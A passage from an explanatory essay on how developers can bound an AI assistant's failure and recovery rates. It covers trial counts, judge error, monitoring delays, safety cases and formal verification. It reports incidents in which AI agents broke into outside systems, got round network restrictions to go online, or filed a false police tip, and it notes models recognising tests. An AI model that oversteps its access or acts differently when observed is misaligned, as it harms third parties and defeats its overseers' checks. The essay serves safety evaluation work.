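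The trials also have to be independent. A developer might apply ten different pushes to each of 300 conversations and count 3,000 trials. If the outcome depends entirely on the conversation, all ten pushes end the same way, so there are effectively only 300 independent trials and the upper bound is 1 percent.

Rare kinds of push need separate trials. If 1 percent of pushes involve self-harm, 3,000 random trials include about 30 of them. If the system recovers in all 30, that shows only that its failure rate for such pushes is below about 10 percent.

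Even a sample with no failures gives a weaker result than a basin guarantee, because it bounds only the average failure rate, while the guarantee holds from every state in the recovery region. After 3,000 clean trials, there could still be a type of conversation, making up 0.1 percent of the total, from which the assistant never returns. Multiplying the average chance of recovery over many shocks is also invalid, because each shock may leave the system in a worse state than the average one.

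### A judge that misses failures

With thousands of trials, a model usually has to judge the outcomes, and any failure it misses is counted as a return. If the judge catches a share s of failures, the recorded failure rate is sp, where p is the true rate, so the upper bound on p becomes 3/(ns). If the judge misses half the failures, a bound of 0.1 percent requires 6,000 trials instead of 3,000.

The value of s is also an estimate. Suppose the judge catches 50 of 100 failures that people had already identified. The developer can then be 97.5 percent confident that it catches at least 40 percent of such failures in general. To keep 95 percent confidence overall, the developer also needs 97.5 percent confidence in the trials, which replaces the 3 in the formula with about 3.7. The developer then needs about 9,300 trials.

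If the judge never catches one type of failure, running more trials won't fix that. As with the maze filter, a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on one type. The known failures therefore have to include every type that matters, and people have to find them by some method other than the judge.

A search can also miss failures because it leaves out the transcripts that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first stage. This second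 search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search that caught only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the broader search, so they may have been easier to find than incidents it didn't know about.

### Chosen attacks and recognisable tests

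The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the system will face. Red-teamers, people who try to make a system fail, choose attacks they expect to work, so their success rate is not the failure rate in ordinary use. It also doesn't bound what a more skilled attacker could achieve. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day.

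An attacker can also keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, about 700 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and a program can make that many in minutes. For deliberate attacks, it makes more sense to specify the attacker's resources than to give a percentage. For example, a developer could report that five specialists with access to the model's weights found no lasting failure in 400 hours.

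Replaying past failures gives another useful but unrepresentative sample. When OpenAI tested new monitoring for models that work on long tasks, it replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards address known problems, but it can't give a rate for new ones, since OpenAI chose only cases that had already gone wrong.

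The model may also recognise that it is in a trial. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which reports that in one set of extreme scenarios, the model often said it was probably being tested. Anthropic left out the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 3,000 trials without a failure may mean only that it recognised each one as a test. Starting each trial from a copy of a real conversation makes the test harder to recognise, though a clumsy perturbation could still reveal it.

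### Return time includes noticing

A model that recovers within a conversation may do so before anyone notices a problem. If recovery depends on people, the recovery time includes how long they take to notice the fault, decide what to do, stop the system and repair it. Companies often publish a figure for only one of these stages.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage from training to release. One is Control Room, a central system that can stop any model running on the company's research computers. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if it goes down itself.

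Much can happen before those 35 seconds begin, as it did in an incident two months earlier. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that got round the network restrictions of its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the month before, staff were expected to pause an activity unless someone dismissed the alert as a false positive within 30 minutes.

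If the 35-second stop had worked and the decision had been immediate, the agent would still have been online for about 16 minutes, nearly all of it before the decision. The faster stop would have made no difference without a decision.

Problems can go unnoticed for far longer outside a monitored training run. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police did not know until Anthropic told them, on October 7 according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

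| Case | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | From the decision to stop until output halts | 35 seconds at most |
| OpenAI's agent, September 2026 | From the first outside question until the run ends | about 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Claude's false tip | From the tip until the police hear of it | 81 days |
| Claude's fourth break-in, January 2026 | From the incident until its discovery | at least 6 months |

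The 81 days are about 200,000 times as long as the 35 seconds, but the two figures measure different things. The first covers detection and reporting, while the second begins after both. For a basin guarantee, T has to cover the whole interval.

How quickly an operator notices a fault depends on how many conversations it checks. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, and reviewers check 1,000 random conversations a day and recognise half of the failures they see. They catch one failure every 20 days on average. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, they need about three times as long, or 60 days, for the same reason that the trial formula contains a 3. Checking 100,000 conversations a day would cut the 60 days to about 14 hours.

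Stopping a model is also only part of returning to a safe region, because the effects of its earlier actions continue. The false tip did little damage because the police website's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. If an action can't be undone, a safeguard has to prevent it, because even a quick return won't reverse it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

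### After the next update

An update produces a system that the trials never sampled, so a claim about the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one. A developer might argue that the claim still holds because the two versions are similar, but the difference between them would have to be very small.

Suppose the old version fails 0.1 percent of the time, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new version's conversations from the old version's is 0.02. The data processing inequality implies that the divergence between their failure rates is at most 0.02. The new version could still fail about 1.2 percent of the time. To guarantee a rate below 0.2 percent, the divergence over a whole conversation would have to be below about 0.0004.

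Repeating the trials is usually simpler. A developer who updates the model every week and wants 95 percent confidence in all 52 weekly claims at once needs about 99.9 percent confidence in each. This raises the number of clean trials from 3,000 to about 7,000 per week. Reusing the same trials is a bigger problem than the computing time. They become less informative if developers use them to choose or train each version, so some of the pushes have to be new each time.

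### A sample claim

A complete claim for a tutoring assistant might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> This claim covers version 4.2 of the assistant, with its present prompt, memory, tools and filter, for pupils aged 11 to 16. The safe region S contains the conversations after which three teachers would accept the assistant's answers to a fixed set of test requests. In at least 99.9 percent of cases, after a push of up to six messages, chosen at random from September's logs, the assistant returns to S within five ordinary turns and stays there for ten more. We have 95 percent confidence in this figure. If a new fault affects at least one conversation in 1,000, we have at least a 95 percent chance of noticing it within two days. The claim expires at the next change to the assistant or on December 31, whichever comes first.

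| Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Six messages | The logs: 12 of 30,000 random conversations contain a longer push |
| Five turns | The teachers' view of how long a pupil can safely use a drifting tutor, and a pilot that shows whether the assistant can meet it |
| Ten more turns | The usual length of the rest of a lesson |
| 99.9 percent | 4,600 trials with no recorded failure, and a judge that caught 340 of 400 known failures |
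| 95 percent confidence | 97.5 percent for the trials and 97.5 percent for the judge |
| Two days | Screening of 2,000 random conversations a day by the same judge |

The 12 longer pushes imply, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 0.065 percent of conversations contain a push outside the limit. The claim does not cover those conversations.

The judge caught 340 of 400 known failures, which shows that it catches at least 81 percent of such failures. The bound on the failure rate is therefore 3.7/(4,600 × 0.81), or about 0.1 percent. For the two-day figure, a fault in one conversation in 1,000 appears four times on average in two days of 2,000 conversations each. The judge catches at least 3.24 of these on average, so the chance that it catches none is at most about 4 percent.

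The claim allows up to 1,000 failures if pupils push the assistant a million times, and it doesn't cover a pupil who searches for weaknesses. It also sets no deadline for repair after the operator notices a fault. The operator could add a deadline by practising restoring an earlier version, but if 20 drills all finished within an hour, that would show only that fewer than 14 percent of restorations take longer.

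### Would a proof be better?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. They propose *guaranteed safe AI*, in which a system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. In a basin guarantee, these three parts correspond to the dynamics, the safe set with the deadline for returning to it, and the certificate.

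One historical comparison is with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. Unlike a sample, a theory can cover conditions that nobody has tested.

The main objection is that a proof applies only to the world model. If the model leaves out something important, the system can fail even though the theorem is true. The total risk is at most the proved risk plus the chance that the world model is wrong. A proof that harm has a one in a million chance therefore gives little assurance if there is a 2 percent chance that the model omits a relevant effect, because the total risk could still be about 2 percent. A tighter proof would hardly lower that figure.

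Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They allow for several world models, and they require the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, overestimating the possibilities where feasible. This works well for a robot whose motor can be off by a known amount. For a conversation, a model that includes every possible message may make a worst-case proof impossible, while a narrower model is more likely to exclude something a real user does.

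### Why testing runs out

Aircraft makers also cannot rely on testing alone. They aim to limit catastrophic failures of a system to about one in a billion flight hours. Under the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. The makers therefore combine tests with arguments about the design.

A clean record is also weak evidence that an equally long run of future trials will be clean. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate between 0 and 100 percent was equally plausible. After n clean trials, the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half for large n. Evidence about how the system works can raise this figure if it makes low failure rates more plausible before testing.

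Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a driver's intervention. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles, but add that this would cease to hold if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. The record gives 63 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million. At 95 percent confidence, the 3/n rule shows only that it is below three in a million.

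Independent safeguards let a developer establish a low failure rate with fewer trials. If two safeguards each miss one failure in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss only one in a million. The developer could establish each rate with about 3,000 trials, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take about 3 million. But if both safeguards are language models with similar training, they may miss the same failures, and the combined rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Proving independence directly would also require millions of trials, so the developer needs some other reason to expect it, such as that one safeguard reads text while the other limits what the assistant's tools can do.

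A developer can run thousands of copies of an assistant at once, which isn't practical with an aircraft, so three million trials may be affordable. It is harder to make the trials resemble deployment, and running more of them doesn't help with that.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine proofs, trials and operating rules, and it shows which evidence each conclusion depends on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as a future goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, which is likely to make it difficult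 to match the rigour of safety cases for aviation or nuclear power.

If a system keeps changing, its developers have to keep the case up to date. If the tutoring assistant gets a new search tool, its recorded state is incomplete and its collection of pushes is out of date, so the evidence no longer supports the return rate. If only the judge changes, the developers can keep the trial transcripts, measure the new judge's error and rescore the transcripts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise applies its risk assessments to models already in use as well as those awaiting release.

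Incidents also test a safety case. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced stronger isolation for its test environments. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that an agent got out in September through a service that looks up internet addresses. A safety case that relied on the August isolation would have lost its support, as would every conclusion that depended on it. OpenAI paused training until it had checked the repair and attacked the system again itself.

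A continuously updated case can still mislead. The developer usually writes it and chooses the evidence. If the developer only patches each incident after it happens, the case will always account for past failures but may never predict the next one. One remedy is to write down in advance which observations would require withdrawing the claim, such as two failures to return to the safe region in a month's random sample.

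### Resistance, resilience and moving the boundary

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *R2AI* that formal guarantees work poorly in open-ended settings, where nobody can anticipate every risk. They propose AI that is both *resistant*, meaning it withstands known threats, and *resilient*, meaning it recovers from unforeseen ones and adapts. This resembles the distinction between staying in a safe set and returning to it, but their distinction depends on whether anyone foresaw the threat.

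Their design has a fast model that responds to threats immediately and a slow one that checks and reasons. A "safety wind tunnel" attacks the system in simulation, and the results feed back into training. The argument for lasting safety has three steps:

1. Verify that the system is within a defined safety margin when it starts.
2. Design each upgrade so that a system within the margin ends up within it again.
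3. Repeat the upgrades, so that the system remains safe by induction.

Mathematical induction requires the second step to work every time. If it only usually works, the risk builds up with each upgrade, as it does with repeated shocks. Sun and colleagues present no experiment that measures how often the second step works. The first step is also demanding, since provable guarantees belong to the highest of the five levels of AI safety they describe.

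If the system leaves its margin, or a new kind of risk appears, Sun and colleagues' reset-and-recover mechanism halts it, redefines the margin and builds a new verified starting point from trusted components. This is closer to a full basin guarantee than a mechanism that only halts the system, because it includes a way to return to a safe state. It still can't help with irreversible harm, and Sun and colleagues concede that advanced AI, unlike an immune system, may not survive a single catastrophic failure.

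Redefining the margin is sometimes necessary, because new evidence can show that the old safe set was wrong. But a developer could also widen S until it includes the system's present state, then report a recovery even though the system hasn't changed. To rule this out, the developer has to test the restored system against both the old and new margins, and justify including every state that falls only within the new one.
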